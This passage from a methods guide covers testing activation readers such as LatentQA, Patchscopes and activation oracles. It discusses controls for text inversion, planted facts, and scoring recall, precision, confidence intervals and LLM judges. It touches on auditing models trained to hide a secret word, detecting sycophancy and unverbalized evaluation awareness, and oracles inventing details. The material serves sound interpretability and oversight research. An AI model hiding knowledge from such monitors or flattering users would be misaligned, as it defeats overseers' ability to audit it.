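| Sport an athlete plays | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
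| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With Llama, the LatentQA-style reader only tied with a text-only model that had no activations, and Patchscopes did much worse. With Ministral, the text-only model scored 0.68, ahead of the LatentQA-style reader at 0.61 and Patchscopes at 0.27. The Patchscopes figures are also rough, since running the same Llama experiment with the computations in a different order raised its average from 0.38 to 0.49.

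Although their averages tied, the LatentQA-style reader was significantly better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on foods. Its advantage on athletes may come from the 20-token limit, because it had learned in training to answer briefly, while the text-only model's answers were often long and unfocused.

The last column of the table comes from a direct test of text inversion. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. Given the activations of every token, it recovered the text almost word for word. On most of the questions, an ordinary Llama given the rebuilt text was about as accurate as the LatentQA-style reader.

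Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher. For example, the best model reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on such reconstructions were still right about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for Patchscopes when it also had one activation and one attempt.

The phrase that the LatentQA-style reader completed didn't name the subject, so the reader must have found the subject in its activations. But these results show that a reader can do well on this test by recovering the text and then answering from its own knowledge, so a high score isn't evidence of what the target knows.

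Zhao and colleagues use text inversion deliberately. Their system reconstructs the source text from one activation, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so anyone can check what the answer was based on. At first the system scored 0.46 on questions about short texts that Llama had processed, compared with 0.48 for a LatentQA reader and 0.42 for an activation oracle. Training it to prefer reconstructions that preserve the gist, details and names raised its score to 0.61. The comparison probably overstates the system's advantage, because the model that graded the answers also supplied the training rewards. Still, it suggests that deliberate text inversion is a hard baseline to beat for any question about the input.

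For a fair comparison, the text-only model needs training in the reader's answer format. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe an early attempt in which they trained a model on the same tasks as their oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of that run to offer it as strong evidence.

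A tie of this kind would also be ambiguous. A text-only copy of the target computes the same activations when it reads the same text, so it may be using the same information the oracle reads. As Bauer and colleagues point out, the oracle would then be no better than the copy for monitoring, but it could still show whether a particular activation contains a given piece of information. If the target has learned planted facts, the text-only model has to be a copy that never learned them.

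A reader can also score below the text-only model because it was given too few activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It outperformed a text-only model only when it had more than about 20 activations.

### The same words in different contexts

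A tester can check whether a reader uses anything besides the words at the tap by holding those words constant and changing what came before them. The study of censored topics included such a test, with 25 pairs of problems. In one pair, the first version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the second gave only its area, so the model lacked a figure it needed. The experimenters picked 54 neutral passages from the model's written reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions of a problem. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

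The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information for 59 percent of the passages when the problem was complete. Its answers varied between passages but hardly ever with the context, so the wording of the passage seems to have determined them.

But the target model may not have noticed that anything was missing. Bauer and colleagues later adapted the test, and describe their version as using questions where the model lacks a key piece of information without recognizing the gap. If an oracle reports no sign of a gap in such a model, it describes the model correctly, even though it misses something about the problem. The tester therefore needs independent evidence that the two states differ in the relevant way, perhaps from what the model writes next.

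Comparing yes/no answers can also hide a difference, because the oracle gives the same answer whether that answer scores slightly higher or much higher than the alternative. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model was telling a user what the user wanted to hear. It was right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, because it answered "no" to nearly everything. But when they compared its scores for "yes" and "no", a case of flattery ranked above an honest answer 83 percent of the time. They argue that earlier reports of chance performance on this task were largely due to where the cutoff fell. The 53 matching classifications could hide a difference in scores in the same way.

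Bauer and colleagues included an activation-sensitivity test in AObench, their collection of tests for oracles. The test gives an oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ in meaning. They report that oracles trained with their improved method did significantly better on it than the original oracles. They also tried training an oracle with rewards for several goals, including changing its answers between contexts, which improved some scores and lowered others.

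An oracle could do well on the activation-sensitivity test just because its answers vary at random. The tester should ask the same question about the same activation several times and count a difference in answers between contexts only if it is larger than the difference between repeated answers.

Passing the test rules out only the simplest form of text inversion, where the reader recovers the words at the tap itself. An activation also carries information about earlier tokens, so the oracle might still recover the words "floor area of 250 square meters" from the activations of a later, neutral phrase.

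Ruling out text inversion completely requires two different internal states with exactly the same text. Denamganaï proposes steering the target, which means adding a vector to its activations to induce a trait, while leaving the transcript unchanged. A monitor that reads only the transcript then has to guess, so any reader that beats chance must be using the activations. The tester has to confirm by other means that the steering worked, for instance by judging what the model writes next, and check that the steered activations aren't too unlike ordinary ones.

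*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that released oracles had some success at a related task, detecting subtle steering toward a pirate persona before the change was visible in the model's writing. So oracles can read more than the text, at least when someone has pushed the activations in a distinctive direction. This result doesn't show whether they can read facts the model has learned.

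### A reader that knows less than the target

By planting knowledge in the target, a tester can change what it knows while keeping the text the same. Li and colleagues used PersonaQA to test readers that had never learned about its invented people, and the prompt gave only a name. The table shows how often each reader reported the attribute in the target's training data.

| Version of PersonaQA | Reader | Country | Food | Drink | Music genre | Sport | Board game |
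|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | Patchscopes | 17% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| Attributes fit the name | LatentQA-style | 72% | 19% | 1% | 33% | 29% | 42% |
| Attributes shuffled | Patchscopes | 9% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Attributes shuffled | LatentQA-style | 3% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Everything made up | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA-style reader's score on countries falls from 72 to 3 percent when the attributes are shuffled, although the target learned from the same number of texts. Li and colleagues also graded the reader's answers about the shuffled target against the original, stereotypical attributes, and 94 percent of its country answers matched. When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, the reader typically still gave the country that his name suggests.

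They take this as evidence that the reader was drawing on its own knowledge of the world. It probably was, but it may instead have picked up an association from the target's activations. The target is also a Llama model, and learning that one Mohammad Aziz is French wouldn't erase any association it has between the name and Pakistan. "Pakistan" would then be a fair report of that association, even though it is wrong about what the target had learned about Aziz.

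The zeros in the last row are hard to interpret. Both readers failed on every attribute even though the target had learned many of the fantasy facts. A prompt that gives only a name may not make the target retrieve the person's favorite sport, and a reader that did detect the sport might have been unable to spell "Zephyrball".

Linear probes give only limited evidence about whether the activations contained the answers. On the larger fantasy dataset, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, Li and colleagues trained probes on activations from 160 people and tested them on 40 others. The probes were right 18 to 38 percent of the time, so the activations may have held some of the information, but only faintly or in a form that was hard to extract. The probes may also have been poor because they were trained on so few people. The readers' scores of zero show that they had no success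 on facts they couldn't guess, but don't establish that they missed information the activations contained.

Karvonen and colleagues obtained better results on their shuffled version. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, then had it read activations from a copy that had learned the PersonaQA facts. Patchscopes answered about 5 percent of open-ended questions correctly, and the fully trained oracles about 14 percent. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, though the amount of oracle training made no clear difference for that model. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained these facts, which suggests that some of the correct answers came from the activations.

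Part of the rise from 5 to 14 percent may come from better guessing. A trained oracle answers in the expected form and may name common foods and sports more often, and some of those answers will be right by luck. Running the same oracle on activations from the original model, with the same names and questions, would show how much guessing contributes. If it scored 4 percent there, the planted facts would account for about 10 of the 14 points. The text is identical in both runs, so text inversion can't explain the difference.

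### A reader that knows more than the target

Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement by training a reader on the fantasy biographies and giving it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A reader that reported only what this target had learned about the people would have scored zero. The next table compares the results with those from a target that had learned the facts.

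| Attribute | Patchscopes, target knows | Patchscopes, target doesn't know | LatentQA-style, target knows | LatentQA-style, target doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 18% | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| Food | 35% | 38% | 25% | 45% |
| Drink | 33% | 34% | 33% | 28% |
| Music genre | 47% | 42% | 23% | 23% |
| Sport | 34% | 35% | 15% | 26% |
| Board game | 43% | 50% | 28% | 28% |

On average, the readers did slightly better when the target model lacked the relevant knowledge. Patchscopes scored 37 percent without it and 35 percent with it, and the LatentQA-style reader scored 27 and 24 percent. The readers probably got a person's name from the activations and supplied the rest themselves.

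Some of the matches must be luck. With ten equally common answers, a reader that picks one at random is right 10 percent of the time, and Patchscopes gets an attempt for every layer. But every match is still a false claim about the target, as is every specific answer that didn't match, because the target has no information about, for example, Gravos Brixuna's favorite sport. The figures of 12 to 50 percent therefore understate how often the readers made false claims about the target. A reader suitable for auditing would have to be able to indicate that the target lacks the requested information.

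The two conditions aren't perfectly matched. When the target knew the facts, Li and colleagues tested the readers on 40 people who were missing from the readers' training data, but in the other condition the readers had apparently been trained on the people in the test. Subtracting one column from the other therefore doesn't measure how much information the readers got from the target.

In a further experiment with the shuffled facts, Li and colleagues separately varied whether the target and the reader had learned them. They copied activations from the target's first ten layers into the same layers of the reader, which then described the person. An ordinary Llama reader was right 1 to 3 percent of the time whether or not the target had learned the facts. When the reader had learned them too, accuracy rose to between 19 and 35 percent. An early activation may contain little more than a name,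 and the reader's remaining layers then retrieve whatever that reader has learned about the person.

### Sharing the words without sharing the facts

These experiments leave testers with a problem, because a reader that has learned the same facts as the target can report them without reading the activation, while one that hasn't may be unable to describe what it reads. Li and colleagues conclude that readers may need to train on the same data as the models they inspect, which would make them much less useful for finding out what a model has learned.

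The dilemma is less severe than it seems, because a reader can learn a word without learning the fact. The shuffled version of PersonaQA uses this. Common answers are still sometimes right by chance, so the reader's score has to be compared with its score on the untaught target.

Fantasy facts can work in the same way if the reader learns the invented vocabulary from other people's biographies. In the experiment where both models had studied the fantasy world, the reader had learned about 160 people and was tested on the remaining 40. The LatentQA-style reader averaged 24 percent, close to the probes' 25 percent. Li and colleagues treat its improvement from zero as a sign that readers depend on knowledge they share with the target. But the reader had never learned what these 40 people like, so the result may equally mean that it could report new facts once it had learned the vocabulary. A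 tester could check by running the same reader on the same 40 names with a target that had never seen the biographies. A fall to around 10 percent would favor the interpretation that the reader can report new facts.

Building the reader from a different model is a limited control because it removes only the knowledge that the two models don't share, and they share nearly all their knowledge of famous facts. A Qwen model, for example, can also name the currency of New Zealand without reading the activation. Such a reader may also be less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it answered between 0 and 20 percent of the questions on each of the six fact types, compared with 41 to 84 percent for a reader built from Llama. They allow that their training may have been inadequate, and Zhao and colleagues did get a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reconstruct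 texts from the activations of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

For natural facts, Li and colleagues suggest looking for questions that the target and the reader answer differently given the same text. Suppose the target consistently attributes an obscure Victorian novel to Charlotte Brontë, while the reader, given only the text, attributes it to Elizabeth Gaskell. If the reader switches to Brontë when it receives the target's activations, but not when it receives activations from an unrelated prompt, its own memory probably doesn't explain the switch. Such questions will be scarce when the reader began as a copy of the target. The target will also answer many of them wrongly, so recall on them may not match recall on questions that both models answer correctly.

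## Scoring recall, precision and disagreement

After running the controls, the tester has several hundred sentences from the reader and has to mark each one against the information the model has. The choice of marking rules, such as how to treat vague answers, can change the same reader's recall by ten points.

### Sorting the answers

Suppose the tester asks an oracle who the target model thinks wrote a novel. The target model knows the author of *Middlemarch* but can't know the author of a novel the tester invented.

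| Kind of answer | Example | Mark for *Middlemarch* | Mark for an invented novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | "George Eliot" | Correct | False claim |
| Wrong answer | "Charlotte Brontë" | Denial and false claim | False claim |
| Explicit denial | "The model doesn't know" | Denial | Correct |
| Vague answer | "A Victorian novelist" | Miss | Too general to score |
| Refusal | "I can't tell", or a blank | Miss | No claim |

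Explicit denials and wrong answers both contradict the model's behavior, but the tester should count them separately because they tend to have different causes. An oracle that wrongly names Brontë may have detected the period and guessed the author. One that answers "no" may give that answer regardless of the activations it reads.

A badly worded question can make it impossible to tell whether an oracle's reply is a refusal, which is about the oracle itself, or an explicit denial, which is about the model. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) give an example in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the experiments on censored topics and the swimming pool. They asked an oracle whether the model was uncertain about something and told it to reply "not sure" if the answer was no. A reply of "not sure" could then mean that the model was certain or that the oracle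 couldn't tell.

Automatic marking can also put answers in the wrong row. Bersia and Gaintseva counted an exact match whenever the oracle's answer contained the secret word, so "leafy" matched "leaf" but "foliage" didn't. They also scored matches in meaning and recorded the probability and rank the oracle assigned to the secret word. A tester who used only the exact rule would mark "foliage" wrong and therefore count it as a denial.

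### The three measures

The basic definitions are simple:

recall = verified facts the reader reports / all verified facts

precision = true claims / all claims that name something the model knows

disagreement rate = items where the reader's statement conflicts with the model's behavior / all items

In a hypothetical test on 500 verified facts and 500 facts the model lacks, a reader reports 310 of the verified facts, explicitly denies 120 and is vague about 70. It also asserts something specific about 100 of the facts the model lacks. Its recall is 310/500, or 62 percent. Of its 410 specific claims, 310 are true, so its precision is about 76 percent. It contradicts the model's behavior on 220 of the 1,000 items (120 + 100), a disagreement rate of 22 percent.

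These figures treat vague answers as misses. If the tester dropped them instead, recall would be 310/430, or 72 percent, and a reader could raise its score by being vague whenever it was unsure. The tester should keep all 500 facts in the denominator and report the 14 percent of vague answers separately. The disagreement rate is even easier to game, because a reader that is vague about everything never disagrees with the model. The rate also combines two errors, so the tester should publish both the 24 percent of verified facts that the reader denies and the 20 percent of absent facts that it makes a claim about.

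Wrong answers on verified facts also lower precision. If 75 of the 120 denials had been wrong author names instead of claims that the model didn't know, they would be false claims about the model. Recall would stay at 62 percent, but precision would fall to 310/485, or 64 percent.

Precision also depends on how many of the facts the model knows. If π is that share, R is recall and F is the rate of false claims on absent facts, then, leaving aside wrong answers on known facts,

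precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The test set was balanced, so π was 0.5. If only one fact in five is present in the model, precision becomes 0.124/(0.124 + 0.16), or about 44 percent. If one in twenty is present, precision is 14 percent. Precision falls because the reader produces more false positives when more facts are absent, even though its error rates stay the same.

An auditor looking for hidden knowledge may ask about many things the model doesn't know, so precision measured on a balanced set will usually overstate the precision the auditor will get. Publishing R and F lets each auditor calculate precision for their own case. F is harder to establish than R because some claims about facts the model seems to lack can't safely be marked false.

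### How uncertain the scores are

A proportion calculated from a sample needs an interval around it. The Wilson interval is a good default. If the reader succeeds on a share s of n independent items, the 95 percent interval is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Precision on a chosen mix of facts combines two samples. One way to get its interval is to work with the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true. Its standard error is √((1 − R)/310 + (1 − F)/100), or about 0.096.

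| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 62% | 58–66% |
| False claims on absent facts | 20% | 17–24% |
| Precision, half the facts known | 76% | 72–79% |
| Precision, one fact in five known | 44% | 39–48% |

The more familiar method, which takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a simulation with a sample size of 100 in which these 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The difference is greatest when the estimate is near 0 or 100 percent. If a reader reports none of 40 facts, the familiar method gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that recall was zero. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 9 percent.

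Many tests of readers are small. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle 15 multiple-choice questions about why a model was changing its line of reasoning. It answered 66 percent correctly, against 47 percent for a model that saw only the text at the tap. The Wilson interval for the oracle's score runs from about 42 to 85 percent, so the test provides little evidence that the oracle was better.

These intervals assume that the items are independent, but facts often come in groups. If 500 facts describe 100 people, a reader that fails to identify a person may miss all five facts about them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that, on popular tests of language models, standard errors that account for such groups can be more than three times as large as those that ignore them.

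The effect can be even larger for activation readers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested four oracles on models that were hiding a secret word, using 20 words and 300 samples per word. When they took the most common of 20 answers, the oracle for Qwen3-8B was right on 83 percent of the samples for "moon" but 12 percent of those for "rock". Its overall accuracy was 40 percent. Treating all 6,000 samples as independent gives an interval of about 39 to 41 percent, but treating the 20 words as the sample gives about 30 to 50 percent, which better indicates how the oracle would do on a new word. Torrielli and colleagues checked their main comparisons by resampling whole words, and a tester can do the same with people, novels or relations.

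### Correcting for imperfect labels

The 500 verified facts probably include some that the model answers correctly without representing them, for instance by guessing from a name. Let p be the share of verified facts that the model really represents, and r the reader's true recall on those. Let f be the rate at which the reader names the right answer for the remaining facts. The reader's reports then come from two groups:

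observed recall = p·r + (1 − p)·f

Solving for r gives

r = (observed recall − (1 − p)·f) / p

With p = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the reader's true recall is (0.62 − 0.01)/0.9, or about 68 percent. The observed figure was too low because it counted the reader as wrong when it didn't name facts the model doesn't represent. At these values, the model doesn't represent 50 of the 500 facts, and the reader names the right answer for five of them. Up to 45 of the reader's 120 denials could therefore be correct.

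The correction doesn't always raise the score. If the reader guesses from the same clues as the target, f is large.

| Share of verified facts represented (p) | True recall if f = 0.1 | True recall if f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 68% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 57.5% |

The correction raises recall when f is below the observed recall and lowers it when f is above. It also changes precision. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.8, 40 of the 310 apparently true reports concern facts the model doesn't represent, so precision on the balanced set is 270/410, or 66 percent.

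Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an older one that makes mistakes. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas for this case, where "sensitivity" corresponds to recall. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two older corrections that apply when the reference test's error rates are known. Someone grading an activation reader has to estimate those rates.

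The tester can estimate p from the impossible facts that went through the same verification. Suppose 500 of 1,000 natural candidates passed, and 10 percent of the impossible facts also passed. If the model represents none of the 500 candidates that failed, those should be 90 percent of the candidates it doesn't represent. That makes about 556 unrepresented candidates, 56 of which passed by luck, so p is about 444/500, or 0.89. The estimate is too low if the model represents some of the facts that failed, and too high if questions about natural facts contain more clues than questions about invented ones.

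The tester can also draw 100 verified facts at random and apply the stricter tests for guessing to them. Suppose 80 pass, 10 turn out to be guesses, and 10 remain unclear because failing a strict test doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Then p is between 0.8 and 0.9 in the sample, and with f = 0.1, true recall is between 68 and 75 percent. Including the sampling error in the observed recall widens this range to 63–80 percent.

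The reader's claims about invented facts don't give a reliable estimate of f, for two reasons. First, the 20 percent false-claim rate in the example counts any specific claim, whereas f counts only claims that name the expected answer. Second, the unrepresented facts that pass verification are not typical. They passed because someone could guess them, so the reader may well guess them too.

For planted facts, a better way to estimate f uses a copy of the target from before it learned them. The tester finds the facts that this copy answers well enough to pass verification, then runs the reader on the copy's activations for the same prompts. The estimate of f is the share of expected answers that the reader names. For natural facts, the tester can use the items that the stricter tests identified as guesses, although there may be too few for a precise estimate.

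Each reader needs its own f, because readers differ in how much they share the target's associations. Suppose one reader has an observed recall of 62 percent with f = 0.1, and another has 64 percent with f = 0.8. With p = 0.9, their true recalls are about 68 and 62 percent, so the first reader is better despite its lower observed recall.

### Vague answers

Jakkli and colleagues collected 77 oracle answers about a model's reasoning on 33 problems in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. Claude Opus, acting as judge, classified 49.4 percent of them as vague or generic. One frequent answer, that the model was uncertain about its calculations, would fit almost any mathematical problem. With 77 answers, the 95 percent interval for the vague or generic share runs from 38 to 60 percent, even if the judge made no mistakes.

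Asking for more detail doesn't necessarily help. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles confidently invented details when pushed to be specific. For instance, while the model worked on a problem about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, an oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. A tester who penalizes only false claims or only vagueness will therefore favor readers with the other fault. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles to give more specific answers, measured hallucination rose early on, which they attribute to the oracles making more claims that could be false.

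A tester can check whether an answer is too vague by seeing if it would fit other items in the set. "A Victorian novelist" fits *Middlemarch*, *Cranford* and *Jane Eyre* equally well. The tester can show people the oracle's answer alongside four possible authors and ask which one it describes. If they choose Eliot only a quarter of the time, as they would by guessing, the answer doesn't identify her, even if it is accurate.

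An oracle may answer vaguely even when it could report more specific information. Torrielli and colleagues found that 98 to 100 percent of their oracles' wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 possible secret words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. When Torrielli and colleagues had the oracles score the 20 candidates on those same samples, the right word ranked first in 32 to 48 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent by chance. They explain that generic words like "secret" take probability away from the right answer when the oracle can write anything.

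So it makes sense to follow up the 70 vague answers in the example with a multiple-choice question. If the reader picks the right author for 40 of them, it probably received some relevant information that it didn't put into words. The tester should report this result separately from the 62 percent, since an auditor often has no list of candidates to offer. The tester should also ask the reader the same questions with unrelated activations, because it may tend to pick famous authors whatever it reads.

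### When another model does the marking

Testers usually use a language model as the judge when there are thousands of answers to grade, but the judge can make mistakes. Bauer and colleagues found it hard to get a judge to separate good oracle answers from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric, and they recommend manual spot checks, especially for vagueness.

A tester who marks a sample of answers by hand can correct for the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same equation as the label correction but solve it for a different unknown. If q₁ is the judge's rate of correctly recognizing the property and q₀ its rate of correctly recognizing that the property is absent, then

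true share = (share the judge reports + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge in the vagueness test recognizes 90 percent of vague answers but also calls 20 percent of specific answers vague. The 49.4 percent of answers it labeled vague would then correspond to a true share of (0.494 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 42 percent. If it called 40 percent of specific answers vague, the true share would be only 19 percent. These error rates are invented, but they show why a judge's verdicts mean little until someone has measured how often it is wrong.

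The hand-marked sample adds its own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues work out one case where the judge reports a share of 30 percent, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. In that case, even with unlimited answers marked by the judge, the tester needs about 200 hand-marked answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

Comparing two readers is riskier, because a judge may be good at marking one and bad at marking the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 when marking answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 when marking answers from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, the corrected estimate favored the worse model with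 high confidence. A judge's accuracy may differ at least as much between an oracle's short replies and an autoencoder's long descriptions, so the tester should hand-mark a sample from each.

### Thresholds and the default "No"

Yes/no questions avoid vague answers, but the answers depend on a threshold. An oracle that gives "No" a high score whatever it reads will print "No" nearly every time, even if its score for "Yes" is higher when "Yes" is correct.

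The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate "Yes" cases from "No" cases, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random case where the right answer is "Yes" gets a higher score for "Yes", relative to "No", than a random case where the right answer is "No". An uninformative score gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUC is central to a dispute about whether oracles can detect sycophancy, which here means giving the answer the user seems to want. Jakkli and colleagues used 10 prompts with a hint about the user's preference and 10 without. The hints changed Qwen3-32B's answers, but its written reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle did poorly, which Bauer and colleagues attributed to its tendency to answer "No". On their own version of the task, this tendency kept its accuracy at 0.50 despite an AUC of 0.83.

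The oracle's habit of answering "No" by default may not explain the earlier result, though. Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.60, rather than an accuracy. If they calculated the AUC from the oracle's printed answers, the default "No" would still have pulled it toward 0.5, because the AUC of a yes/no answer is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case. But if they used the oracle's scores, the default can't be the reason.

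Sample size may matter more. With 10 cases of each kind, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.85 around an AUC of 0.60, which includes both chance and 0.83. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its own training data, so that score doesn't show how much the oracle missed. The two studies also used different versions of the task. The 0.83 result makes it hard to argue that these oracles can't detect sycophancy at all, but settling the dispute would take a larger test that both sides accept.

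A default "No" is especially misleading when the question is whether the model knows something, because every default answer about a verified fact looks like a denial that the model knows it. Suppose the oracle's scores for known and unknown facts follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUC of 0.83. Its bias toward "No" puts the average score for known facts two standard deviations below the threshold for "Yes". The table shows the effect of moving that threshold.

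| Threshold | Recall | False claims on absent facts | Precision, half known | Precision, one in five known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle's own | 2% | 0.04% | 98% | 93% |
| Set to allow 5% false claims | 38% | 5% | 88% | 66% |
| Midway between the two groups | 75% | 25% | 75% | 43% |

At its own threshold, this oracle answers "no" for 98 percent of the facts the model knows. Those answers alone would suggest that it detects almost nothing, but its scores contain a fair amount of information.

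The simplest check is to compare the denial rate on verified facts with the rate on absent ones. If both are 98 percent, the denials carry no information about what the model knows. Reversing the question also helps, because an oracle that answers "No" to both "Does the model know who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "Is the model ignorant of who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has contradicted itself. Another option is to make the oracle choose between "known" and "unknown" instead of "Yes" and "No". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses this format with "evaluation" and "deployment".

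Anyone who adjusts the threshold should choose it on a separate set of facts and then keep it fixed, because choosing the value that scores best on the test set exaggerates the reader's ability. AUC should accompany recall rather than replace it, because an auditor eventually has to decide what to do about a particular answer. Recall at a fixed rate of false claims, such as 5 percent, is more useful for that decision.

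### Agreement among repeated answers

A tester can often find the more reliable answers by asking the reader the same question several times. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item from an oracle reading the Taboo models and kept an item only if at least eight of them agreed. The oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6 percent of the time without this filter and 94.3 percent of the time on the items that passed it, which were only 19.4 percent of the total.

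Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would get 466 right without the filter. The filter keeps 194 answers, of which about 183 are right, so it discards about 283 correct answers along with most of the wrong ones. Recall over the whole set falls from 47 to 18 percent. An auditor who wants a few reliable leads may accept that loss. But the filter makes it even less safe to conclude anything from the absence of an answer from a reader, so a tester who uses it should publish recall before and after filtering.

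Answers that agree can still be wrong, because a reader can repeat a mistake. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number a model was about to produce, it answered 10 whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. An oracle that gives the same answer for different activations could pass the filter on every item, so the tester should check that the agreed answers change when the activations do.

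Torrielli and colleagues compared agreement with four other ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. They used AUC to measure how well each one separated right answers from wrong ones. They also measured calibration, which is whether answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. To do this they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

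ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An ECE of 0 is ideal. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for each of the 20 candidate words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the answer the oracle wrote | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
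| Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

Scoring the candidates separated right from wrong answers best on every oracle. It also raised accuracy from 22–43 percent to 53–65 percent, but it requires a list that contains the right answer. Asking the oracle to state its confidence was useless. The oracle built from Gemma 2 wrote "100" on almost every sample, and the one built from Qwen3.6 gave higher confidence on average to its wrong answers.

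For free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agree. Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, and the best setting varied from 1.0 to 2.0 between oracles. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a reasonable setting. A tester with verified facts already has known answers, and can also use them to fit a formula that converts raw confidence into a better estimate of accuracy.

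But a formula fitted to some facts may not work on others. Torrielli and colleagues fitted one to the Qwen3-8B oracle's answer probabilities on a random half of the samples, and the calibration error on the other half fell from 0.26 to 0.02. When they fitted it on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from 0.17 to 0.13. The words were all common English ones, but some were so much easier to read than others that confidence calibrated on ten was a poor guide to accuracy on the rest.

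## Checking whether a missed fact was in the activation

In the scoring example, the reader denied 120 of the 500 verified facts and was vague about 70. Even if the target model learned all 190 of those facts, they may not have been in the activations the reader received. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers set by training, but it computes activations anew for each text. A fact stored in the weights appears in an activation only when something in the text triggers its recall, and then only at certain layers and positions.

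Position matters because, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, an activation in these models depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. In "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", the activations at "Who wrote" are the same whichever novel follows, so they can't identify Eliot. The model may also retrieve a fact at a later token than the one whose activation is read. If a prompt begins with the title and then asks for the author, the model processes the title before the question.

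### How a fact reaches the answer

Two early studies gave the standard account of factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, the corrupt-and-restore method that Saynova and colleagues later used to tell recall from guessing. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,000 factual statements, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Corrupting the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct completion by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the MLPs, so they proposed that the middle-layer MLPs store facts and that attention later copies the retrieved information to the end of the prompt.

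Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information as it moved through GPT-2 and GPT-J. They stopped the last position from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and did so at earlier layers. They describe recall as three steps:

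1. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the activation at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation, such as "wrote", reaches the last position in the prompt.
3. The last position uses the relation to pick out the matching attribute.

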